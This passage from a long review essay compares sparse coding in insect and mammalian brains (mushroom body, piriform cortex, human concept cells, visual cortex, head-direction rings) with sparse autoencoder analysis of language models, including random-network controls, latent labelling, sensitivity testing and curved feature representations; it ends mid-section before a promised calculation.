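The mushroom body's closest counterpart in mammals is the piriform cortex. *Feedback inhibition and its control in an insect olfactory circuit* notes that neurons in both areas respond to an odour with only an impulse or two, while neurons nearer the nose or antennae fire in vigorous bursts. In 2009, Stettler and Axel imaged mouse piriform cortex and found that each odour activated 3% to 15% of the neurons. The active cells were scattered, with no visible map of odour types.

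Which cells respond to an odour also changes over time. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded from the same piriform neurons in mice over several weeks. Responses were stable within a day, but a linear classifier trained to identify odours on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. Smelling an odour every day slowed this drift. If a mouse can still recognise a familiar smell after a month, later brain areas must either keep adjusting to the changing code or rely on something more stable than the responses of particular cells.

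Even over short periods, some cells respond more reliably than others. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* found a continuous range in both the mushroom body and piriform cortex, from cells that respond almost every time to cells that respond unpredictably. Reliable cells help an animal quickly tell very different odours apart, but they tend to respond to both odours when two are similar. Unreliable cells can distinguish similar odours, but the animal needs more training to use them. A researcher who labelled only the reliable cells would miss much of the information that distinguishes similar odours.

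### The cost in generalisation

The overlap that makes two odours hard to distinguish also lets an animal apply what it has learned to a new example. Suppose B in the earlier calculation is a second encounter with A in slightly different air. With a threshold of four active inputs, 72% of the cells that stored the memory respond again, compared with only 21% if all seven inputs must be active.

In 2013, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied this trade-off for neurons that combine several sources of information through random connections. They found that the share of inputs a neuron responds to controls the balance between discrimination and generalisation. In every realistic case they analysed, the best share was close to 10%. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a related trade-off, in which random combinations of variables make stimuli easier to tell apart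 but generalise poorly, while simpler, more structured responses do the opposite.

Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* that the best level of sparseness depends heavily on the task. Their model applies to the mushroom body and to the cerebellum, a brain area involved in movement, where a similar expansion occurs. If x is a list of task variables, the activity of the expanded layer is

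h = max(Jx − θ, 0)

J contains random connection strengths, and raising the threshold θ makes fewer units active. Only the connections from h to an output unit learn.

Xie and colleagues first trained the network to sort random patterns into two categories and tested it on noisy copies of them. It did best with fewer than 10% of the units active, regardless of the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the number of task variables. They then trained it on tasks where the output changes gradually with the input, such as predicting a limb's future position from its current position and the movement command. The best code for these tasks was much denser, especially when the output changed slowly and there were few training examples. Nearby inputs need similar outputs in these tasks, so overlapping activity lets the network apply what it learns from one input to its neighbours.

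This could explain why Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about separate odours, are sparsely active, while several studies have found dense activity in the cerebellum. It also means no single level of sparseness is best for a brain.

In *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, Spanne and Jörntell (2015) go further, arguing that weaker generalisation is an especially serious drawback of sparse coding, and that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the learning speed and memory capacity that researchers had credited to sparseness. In Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think*, Jörntell says that a brain using sparse coding "would not be able to generalise".

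That statement is too strong for a code like the fly's. In the earlier calculation, with 6% of cells active, two similar odours still share more than a third of their active cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* argues for moderate sparseness on these grounds. A local code, with one Kenyon cell per odour, could represent only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond.

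Even on this defence, a code can be too sparse, so much of the disagreement is about how sparse a code should be. Neither the defence nor Lin and colleagues' experiment settles whether inhibition could provide the same benefits without sparse activity. The experiment can't separate the effects of inhibition from those of sparseness, because blocking APL removed both.

### SAEs on random networks

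The mushroom body illustrates Földiák's point that sparseness alone does not determine what the units represent. This weakens the case for the third premise behind SAEs. The comparison with SAEs is an inference, and it is limited because an SAE learns to reconstruct its input, whereas random wiring does not. But it suggests a control experiment that measures how much of an SAE's apparent success remains when the language model or the dictionary is random.

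In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of various sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. They used another language model to describe the latents and test the descriptions. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random and trained models had similar scores for both latent descriptions and reconstruction. High average scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found something the language model learned.

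The result makes sense because even a random network's activations carry the structure of the text. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers can mix these vectors while preserving information about which token each came from. A latent that responds to a single token can therefore be sparse and easy to describe.

According to Heap and colleagues, latents from random networks tend to respond to particular tokens, while trained networks also produce latents that respond to many different tokens with a related meaning. A test that only checks whether a description predicts a latent's activity can give both kinds a perfect score, so they recommend also measuring how abstract latents are and routinely including random networks for comparison.

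### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used three controls:

- The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- The encoder stays random, and only the decoder learns.
- The decoder learns, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

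The control with a random encoder is closest to the mushroom body, where mostly fixed connections produce the sparse code and learning happens at the output.

On real language models, these controls came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 for interpretability against the trained SAEs' 0.90, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known properties of text from a few latents. When the researchers edited latents to change the model's behaviour, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms.

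The theory of random expansion helps explain the detection scores. Among many thousands of sparse units, a few may happen to track a given property, and a researcher with labelled examples can pick them out. The fly does something similar when dopamine changes the connections of whichever Kenyon cells are active during a shock. Learning successfully from the units doesn't show, in either case, that each unit has a meaning.

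The third control may be less random than it seems. A unit vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore move each latent a long way towards a real feature without breaking the limit. The other two controls also learn half of the SAE from data. The comparison shows that an SAE can get the usual scores without an accurate dictionary, but it does not show that trained directions are no better than random ones.

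Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 85% in Tang, Saini and colleagues' test on artificial data. The difference suggests that recovery depends heavily on how researchers generate the data, and nobody knows which artificial dataset most resembles a language model.

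Given these controls, the best evidence that latents reflect learning comes from those that the structure of the input could not easily produce. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. A network with random weights would be unlikely to give these inputs a common direction, so the latent probably reflects something the model had learned. Such examples are better evidence than a high average score, but a few striking ones do not show what share of the dictionary is like them.

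## Memory: what a highly selective cell represents

Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent resembles some cells in the human brain that respond to one person or place across different photographs and names. Neuroscientists have debated for two decades what such a cell represents, partly because they can show each patient only about a hundred pictures. The debate bears on the fourth premise behind SAEs, that a unit that seems to respond to one thing represents it. None of the brain studies below examined SAEs, so the comparisons with latents are inferences.

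### Concept cells

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips let researchers record neurons in the medial temporal lobe (MTL). The MTL includes the amygdala and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events.

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure. In a screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends, each shown six times for one second. Within a few hours, the researchers run further tests with the people or things that activated a neuron. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports neurons, found this way, that respond to very different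 pictures of the same person or thing. The best-known neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, places and animals.

Researchers later found that such neurons, now called concept cells, also respond to a person's written or spoken name. The cells can fire when a patient imagines or remembers the person, but they do not fire if a picture appears too briefly for the patient to recognise it. Researchers could tell from the cells' activity which person a patient was seeing, but generally not which photograph.

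In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) traces the term "grandmother cell", meaning a cell that responds to only one thing, to a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. Lettvin told his students about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells that held a patient's memories of his mother, and then turned to grandmother cells. The term never became precise. Barwich notes that it was unclear whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether her voice or the smell of her house would activate it.

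Some concept cells are clearly not grandmother cells. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Neurons that responded to only one person in the whole set of pictures are harder to classify.

### The sampling problem

If a cell doesn't respond to 80 pictures, that is weak evidence that it responds to nothing else. Suppose the pictures were a random sample of everything a patient knows. A cell that responds to 3.7% of those things would still respond to none of the 80 pictures about one time in 20. If the patient knows 20,000 things, that cell responds to more than 700 of them.

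*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated the percentage from 1,425 units recorded in 11 patients. A unit is a set of impulses that appear to come from one neuron, or sometimes from several that the software cannot separate. The researchers counted a response if a unit fired at least twice and its activity rose more than five standard deviations above its level before the picture appeared. They assumed that all units respond to the same share of things, at first treated every possible share as equally likely, and then used Bayes' rule to update those probabilities with each session's results.

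The average estimate was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a threshold of three standard deviations. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, 0.54% means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150. Waydo and colleagues consider the estimate an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent neurons and the patients were seeing familiar things. A smaller bias lowers the estimate, since some of the recorded neurons may have no role in recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raised it to 0.9%.

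The table shows what researchers would see if they showed 100 random pictures to someone who knows 20,000 things.

| Share of things that activate the cell | Number of things | Chance that it responds to any picture | Share of responding cells that respond to exactly one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 39% | 77% |
| 2.6% | 520 | 93% | 21% |

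A cell that responds to 0.5% of things, such as 100 out of 20,000, has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of responding to none of 100 test pictures. It has a 39% chance of responding to at least one, and in 77% of those cases it responds to exactly one. So if the cell responds at all, it will usually appear to respond to only one thing, even though it responds to 100.

The same arithmetic is evidence against strict grandmother cells. An average session included 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to only one thing out of 20,000, about 0.2 units per session would respond to any of the pictures, but Waydo and colleagues found an average of 7.9. The familiarity of the pictures could explain some of this fortyfold difference, but probably not all of it.

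Their own model did not fit perfectly either. It assumed that every cell responded to the same 0.54% share of stimuli, and it predicted 15.9 responsive units per session, twice as many as they found. An overestimate like this would occur if a few cells responded readily and most hardly ever did. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that pattern in later recordings by counting how many neurons responded to none, one, two or more of about 100 pictures. A model with a single percentage for all cells fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to about 0.1%.

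On these figures, the 7% produce about two-thirds of all responses, so experimenters who study responsive cells have an unusual sample. The division into two groups is approximate because the data cannot separate cells with similar response rates. The model also fitted less well in some other parts of the MTL. Magyar and Collins suggest that the groups may depend on the stimuli, so a cell that almost never responds to famous people might respond often to music.

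Even an extremely selective cell could respond to many things. Magyar and Collins lowered the figure for the larger group to about 0.06% after allowing for units that contain two neurons. If a person stores a million concepts, including memories of individual events, a cell at that rate would respond to 600 of them. It may represent fewer, because one picture may bring several concepts to mind at once. For example, a cell that responds to a picture of Aniston might represent a particular episode of *Friends* that the picture brings to mind.

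### Memories of single events

A concept cell responds to a person whenever that person appears, but a memory of an event also has to include when and where it happened. In computational models of the hippocampus, each event is stored in a small group of cells that overlaps little with the groups for other events, so new memories do not overwrite old ones.

Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, looked for such a code in 34 patients. The patients read a series of words in which every word appeared twice, and judged each time whether the word was new or repeated. A concept cell should respond to its word both times, but a cell that stores the event of reading the word should respond strongly only to the repetition. For each neuron and word, the researchers counted the impulses and adjusted the count for the neuron's usual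 activity. They then compared the distribution of counts for new words with the distribution for repeated words. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few repeated words, the distribution for repeated words will have a longer upper tail and so greater skewness.

In the hippocampus, the skewness of the count distribution was 2.77 for repeated words and 2.09 for new ones (p = 0.002). Removing the highest 0.25% of counts from each distribution eliminated the difference. The amygdala and two frontal areas showed no significant difference.

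Urgolites and colleagues also report that the neurons behind this signal responded strongly to an average of only 1.66 repeated words each. Much of that apparent selectivity comes from the cut-off, which kept only the top 0.25% of counts. These were 186 counts from 112 neurons. Scattering 186 counts at random over all 396 recorded neurons would give an average of about 1.25 per neuron that received any. The difference between repeated and new words is better evidence, because the cut-off did not create it.

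Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for the same signal in another laboratory's recordings, which included 736 hippocampal neurons from 79 sessions with 55 participants. The participants had studied pictures and later tried to tell them from new ones.

| Pictures compared with new ones | Skewness in the hippocampus (old, new) | p value |
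|---|---|---|
| All old pictures | 4.17, 3.05 | 0.070, one-tailed |
| Remembered pictures only | 4.82, 3.05 | 0.036, two-tailed |
| Pictures for which the neuron's firing had gone from low to high during study | 6.79, 3.05 | 0.004, two-tailed |

The overall result was borderline. The difference in the hippocampus alone was not significant, and the test of whether it was larger there than in the amygdala gave p = 0.049. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p values. The results for the subsets were stronger, and the third remained significant after correction for testing four firing patterns. But the subsets come from the same recordings and share a comparison group, so they are not independent confirmation. Tallman and colleagues also expected the signal for neurons whose firing was high both before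 and during study, but did not find it.

Together, the two studies provide moderate evidence of a very sparse memory signal in the hippocampus. They share some authors and use similar methods, and both depend on a tiny fraction of the data.

### Does the context change the response?

Cells that store events should respond to a particular combination of elements, such as a friend in a certain café. In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) asked 16 participants to imagine stories that linked an animal to two other pictures, then to recall those pictures when they saw the animal. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 fired unusually strongly both when a participant learned a particular story and when the participant recalled it, significantly more neurons than expected by chance. The analysis excluded neurons that seemed to respond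 to the animal itself.

The 136 neurons are 23% of the total, but Kolibius and colleagues warn that this percentage does not measure sparseness, because each neuron has more chances to qualify when a participant learns more stories. Once the analysis accounted for the smaller number of forgotten stories, the neurons were no more common for remembered stories than for forgotten ones, which weakens their link to successful memory.

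*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested context more directly. Nine patients repeatedly learned and recalled four short stories, usually two about each of two people. In one, the actor Jackie Chan appears at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while the patient learned the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. A decoder that used all the units identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time; chance was 50% for both.

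In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) use this result against the claim that neurons represent whole episodes. They object that Kolibius and colleagues compared learning and recall only once for each story, and did not test two memories that involved the same person. A participant might have thought of the same person during both learning and recall. In Arruda and Quian Quiroga's account, concept cells represent the elements of an event, and the hippocampus links those elements by activating their cells together. If two people met at a party, some cells may come to respond to both of them.

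The 2025 experiment is good evidence that ordinary concept cells ignore context, but weaker evidence that no cells represent combinations. If each story had its own cells, and each story's cells made up 0.1% of the total, the 737 recorded units would include only about three of them across all four stories, which an experiment could easily miss. The patients also learned the same stories 10 to 15 times, which is unlike remembering something that happened once.

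### Concepts, visual features and categories

A different challenge is that the cells may respond to how things look. Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces that share visual features. If so, a neuron might respond to two actors because they look alike, not because they appeared in the same film.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study showed each picture only once and counted any rise of two standard deviations as a response, so many of the responses could be false. Waydo and colleagues had already found that thresholds below three standard deviations pick up many random fluctuations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga add that neurons selective for one person responded after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception, and that faces close together in the study's space of features might also be related in meaning. As a counterexample,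 they show a neuron that responded to two actors from the *Rocky* films, Mr. T (both photographs and his written name) and Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who was also in the films.

The response to a written name is the most persuasive part of this reply, because a name looks nothing like a face. The late response is weaker evidence, since a memory system could also group people by appearance. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are defending a theory that Quian Quiroga helped found. Also, one neuron cannot show how common either kind of response is.

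Whole populations of MTL neurons also carry information about categories. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. Classifiers trained on some members of a category also worked on members left out of training. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, She, Moore and colleagues (2025) decoded five categories, such as animals and tools, from recordings in 24 patients and reported that 70–80% of hippocampal neurons contributed.

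That percentage includes every neuron whose activity she and her colleagues' decoder gave any nonzero weight, even if the neuron never fired strongly enough to count as responding in a screening session. The decoder also relied on when neurons fired within a two-second window, and a version that used only their average rate over that window did no better than chance. The percentage is therefore compatible with a sparse code, because a few strong responses to individual people can coexist with weaker differences between categories spread across many cells.

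### Selective units without sparsity

A unit can be selective even if the code as a whole is not sparse. Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025) demonstrated this in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, using a model trained on English Wikipedia. For each pair of words in a 9,376-word vocabulary, they measured how much more often the two occur close together than chance would predict, and set negative values to zero. They then fitted two lists of 300 numbers for each word, so that multiplying one word's first list by another's second list, number by number, and summing the products approximated the value for that pair.

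One version of the model required the numbers to be nonnegative and penalised activity to make them sparse. Another also required nonnegative numbers, but encouraged different units to be uncorrelated instead of penalising activity. Both produced many units whose ten strongest words shared a meaning, such as games or presidents. When Haga and colleagues removed the nonnegativity requirement from the second version, its units became significantly less specific. They concluded that nonnegativity, but not sparsity, is essential for concept-specific units in their model.

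A small example shows why nonnegativity might have this effect. Suppose one word has the values (1, 0) on two units and another has (0, 1). Rotating both lists of every word by 45 degrees leaves all the multiplied results unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. But the two words now have the values (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each unit responds to a mixture of the two meanings. A model that forbids negative values cannot use this solution, so it is more likely to keep the meanings on separate units.

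In the version without a sparsity penalty, the words themselves had distributed codes. On average, a word's largest value made up only about 5% of its total. "France" combined a unit for French things with one for countries, among others, and "Berlin" combined units for German things and for capitals. Changing two of the 300 units was usually enough to solve analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to Paris".

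An older word model, CBOW, had units that looked almost equally specific when judged by their ten strongest words, but it did much worse at analogies when only a few units could change. Units with similar lists of top examples can therefore work quite differently.

SAE latents are usually nonnegative too, so some of their apparent meaning might come from that constraint rather than from sparsity. Researchers could test this by training a nonnegative dictionary on the same activations, with uncorrelated units and no sparsity penalty. The word model does not show what the result would be, because it was trained on word counts rather than a network's activations.

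### Labels from the strongest examples

Naming a latent after its strongest examples relies on a biased sample, even when researchers search millions of passages. Suppose a latent is active for two unrelated topics, with values around 10 for the first and 6 for the second. The top 20 passages will all be about the first topic, no matter how much text researchers search. If 10% of the active passages are about the second topic, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

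In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related problem in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. Each collection covered only a narrow part of the language, much as a set of celebrity pictures covers only part of what a patient knows. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues later recommended basing automated labels on examples from the full range of activation strengths, because labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow.

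Labeling a latent with a concept also implies two claims that need separate tests: specificity, meaning that the concept is present whenever the latent is active, and sensitivity, meaning that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. The Aniston neuron's silence on 80 other pictures was evidence of specificity, and its response to seven different photographs of her was evidence of sensitivity.

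In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues tested how specific four latents were, labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations of each, from weak to strong, and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the label. Text that strongly activated a latent matched its label well, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge latent was weakly active for other bridges and tourist attractions.

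Templeton and colleagues suggest that a low value might mean that the model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the text is about something related. It might also be an error in the SAE. These explanations have different consequences for anyone using the latent as a detector, but the ratings don't show which one applies.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, because measuring it requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. In a basic check using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents in every language. This is good evidence that the latent is sensitive to its concept, but a famous bridge is an easy case, and the check does not show how often the latent misses less direct references.

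Some concepts had no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Concepts that were rarer in the training data were less likely to have their own latent.

### Measuring sensitivity

In 2025, Tian, Tian and Hu developed a test of sensitivity that does not depend on a written label. They gave a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write new passages with the same properties, and checked whether the latent was active on the new text. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate. Human reviewers confirmed that the new passages resembled the originals, so poor imitation was not the main cause of these failures.

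Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became larger in all seven types tested. Feature splitting and absorption may explain part of this decline. A latent that misses some words because of splitting or absorption can still have a label that fits every top example.

A latent can also look more specific in a test than it is in use. Suppose a concept is present on one token in 10,000, and a latent is active on 90% of those tokens and on 0.1% of all others. In a test where half the tokens have the concept, 99.9% of the latent's activations would be correct. In ten million tokens of ordinary text, the latent would be active on about 900 tokens with the concept and about 10,000 without it, so only about 8% of its activations would be correct. Researchers therefore need to test labels on text in which the concept is as rare as it will be in practice.

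### Testing a language model more thoroughly than a patient

Researchers can largely solve the basic sampling problem for latents. If a latent is active on one token in a million, it should be active about ten times in a sample of ten million tokens. If it is inactive on three million random tokens that lack the concept, researchers can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than one such token in a million. They don't need to show the model the same text six times, because its activations hardly vary between repetitions.

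Researchers studying language models can also look for inputs that a random sample would miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed in 2025 that the words a latent makes a model more likely to produce can suggest texts that activate it. They used this method to activate latents that other researchers had assumed were dead. Neuroscientists have no comparable method for finding what would activate a silent cell in a patient's hippocampus.

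The disputes about concept cells suggest more controlled tests for a language model's latents. A researcher could test whether a latent depends on context by putting the same name into thousands of different stories, instead of the four that a patient had time to learn. They could separate a concept from its surface features by replacing the name with a description, a misspelling or a translation. Measuring the latent's value each time would show how much it depends on the person, the wording and the combination of the two.

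More text will not help distinguish two properties that nearly always occur together. Passages about Jennifer Aniston often mention *Friends*, so a latent for the actress and a latent for the series could have almost the same top examples. To tell them apart, a researcher has to think of both possibilities and then test passages that mention one without the other.

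## Dense, mixed and continuous codes

The first premise behind SAEs is that an activation is a sum of separate features, each present to some degree. Giving a latent a short label relies on the same premise. Several findings about the brain fit it poorly. Some neurons respond to combinations of variables, responses in visual cortex vary along thousands of dimensions, and some brain areas represent continuous quantities with rings or sheets of activity. These findings limit what a dictionary of separate features can describe, but they do not rule out sparse coding.

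### Neurons that respond to combinations

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and short-term memory. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in turn, from a set of four, and had to remember them and their order. In the recognition task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, it picked the two objects in order from a larger display. Two tasks with 12 possible sequences each make 24 conditions.

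Many of the neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that they responded to combinations of task and object. The most useful mixtures are nonlinear, as when a neuron fires for object A only in the recall task. Such neurons help in the same way as cells that fire only for a mixture of two odours. They let an output neuron learn rules that depend on combinations, even though it only adds up its inputs.

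Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by counting how many two-group sortings of the conditions a linear readout could perform. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. If every neuron added up separate effects, the 24 average responses would span at most seven dimensions: one for the task and three for the identity of each of the two objects. A standard counting theorem then limits a linear readout to about 780,000 sortings, less than 5% of the total. Nonlinear mixing can make all 16.8 million possible.

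The measured dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made errors, although a decoder could still identify the objects on error trials. The monkeys therefore seemed to lose the combinations rather than forget the objects. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. These results are correlations, so some other lapse could have caused both the errors and the change in activity.

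Mixed selectivity is a problem for Barlow's idea that each high-level neuron represents one describable event. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) even reports cells that changed what they encoded between tasks. Mixed selectivity is less of a problem for sparse coding, because a dictionary with one element for each of the 24 conditions would describe the average responses exactly, with one element active at a time. But that dictionary would not show that the conditions come from two tasks and four objects.

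An SAE could hide structure in a language model in the same way, although Rigotti and colleagues did not study this. A latent for "legal terms in French" might reflect a combination the model computes, or it might be a product of feature splitting. Researchers could compare average activations for four matched sets of text: legal French, legal English, everyday French and everyday English. If the features add, legal French minus legal English should equal everyday French minus everyday English. A consistent mismatch would be evidence of a nonlinear combination.

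### The spread of variance in V1

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a population's responses vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. A 2019 study applied a version of this method to about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, which saw about 2,800 natural images twice each. To exclude noise, the researchers counted only variance that repeated between the two presentations. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. This pattern remained when they removed the corresponding power law from the images.

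The exponent matters because it limits how smoothly responses can change with the stimulus. Suppose the stimulus is an angle, so the components are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on around the circle. When the angle changes slightly, the squared change in the nth wave is proportional to n² times that wave's variance. These squared changes have a finite sum only if the variance falls faster than 1/n³. For stimuli that vary along d dimensions, the exponent must exceed 1 + 2/d, which is close to 1 for natural images because they vary along many dimensions. If the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes to an image could cause large changes in the response. The original analysis concluded that V1 spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses smooth.

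In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) found a bias in that estimate. The original method estimated components from noisy responses, so it could find the wrong directions. In simulations based on the seven original recordings, it underestimated the exponent even when the true spectrum was an exact power law. With a new method, two exponents fitted the real data better than one. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* reports these exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest.

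A rough calculation with these rounded exponents and 10,000 components shows what changes:

| Components | Share of variance if it falls as 1/n | Share with two exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30% | 30% |
| 11–100 | 23% | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 23% | 22% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 24% | 14% |

Pospisil and Pillow emphasise that ten components hold about 30% of the variance, but the original law gives the same share in this calculation. The main difference is that the last 9,000 components matter less. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the approach as overturning prior results. An exponent of 1.2 does undermine the claim that V1 sits exactly at the limit of smoothness, because it is safely above that limit. But hundreds of components still carry part of the signal.

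Evidence from other species is more limited. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent near 1, but it used only 166 neurons and the original method.

A sparse code can have many dimensions, because the number of dimensions describes the whole set of responses, not the response to one image. If each of 1,000 cells fired equally often and always alone, the code would be as sparse as possible, yet its variance would be spread evenly over 999 dimensions. The steady decline of the variance spectrum in V1 is harder to reconcile with redundancy reduction, which favours uncorrelated cells and therefore a flatter spectrum.

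If language model activations have a tail of small components like the one in the V1 recordings, an SAE with a fixed limit on active latents would have to leave much of it out. Whether that matters depends on what the model does with those components, which we can't learn from recordings of V1.

### Rings and sheets of activity

A head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular way. At any moment, the firing rates of N such cells define a point in N-dimensional space. As the animal turns through a full circle, the point moves once around a ring. Neuroscientists call such a curve, or a smooth surface with more dimensions, a manifold.

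In mice, *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* found a ring during both waking and REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* shows that researchers can construct the ring without using head measurements, then read the animal's direction from its position on the ring.

Grid cells fire at many places in a room, arranged in a repeating triangular pattern. In a group of grid cells with the same spacing, the original activity returns when the animal moves one full step along either of two axes of the pattern. Two quantities that each wrap around like this define a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In rats, *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* found signs of a torus in five of six groups of cells during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The group that showed no torus in either stage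 had only 72 recorded cells, which may have been too few. A sleeping rat is not moving around a room, so the shape probably comes from the connections between the cells. According to *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, a network that tracks position by adding up the animal's movements could explain the torus.

Continuous codes can still be sparse, because each head-direction cell fires for only a limited range of angles and the rest can stay silent. But the cells are not separate features. A list of cells and their preferred directions leaves out the most important fact, that the directions form a ring. To address this problem, the sparse coding researchers Chen, Paiton and Olshausen proposed a method in 2018 that combines a sparse dictionary with a map of how its elements relate to each other.

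### Curved features in language models

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found similar rings in language models. They grouped GPT-2 SAE latents that had similar directions. In the activations reconstructed by some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. They also tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing an activation's position on the circle changed the answer in the expected way.

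A point on a circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, so it is still a sum of two directions. But these directions are not separate features with their own meaning and strength, as the first premise requires. Tuesday has no separate "cosine" property, and rotating both axes by the same angle would describe the circle equally well. Engels and colleagues called a multidimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that either vary independently or never occur together.

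Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They put different values into a fixed sentence, such as "They are {age} years old", and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, days formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed how likely the model was to continue with words such as "freezing", "warm" or "hot".

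The sentences were designed to vary in one way, which makes a simple shape more likely to appear, so the effects on the model's output are better evidence than the plots. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the mathematical definition.

### How an SAE tiles a curve

An SAE can represent a curve by assigning a separate latent to each stretch, much as head-direction cells divide up the possible directions. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at zero, and n latents point in evenly spaced directions around it. The calculation below compares an SAE that can use one latent per point with an SAE that can use two, and gives the error as a share of the total squared length.

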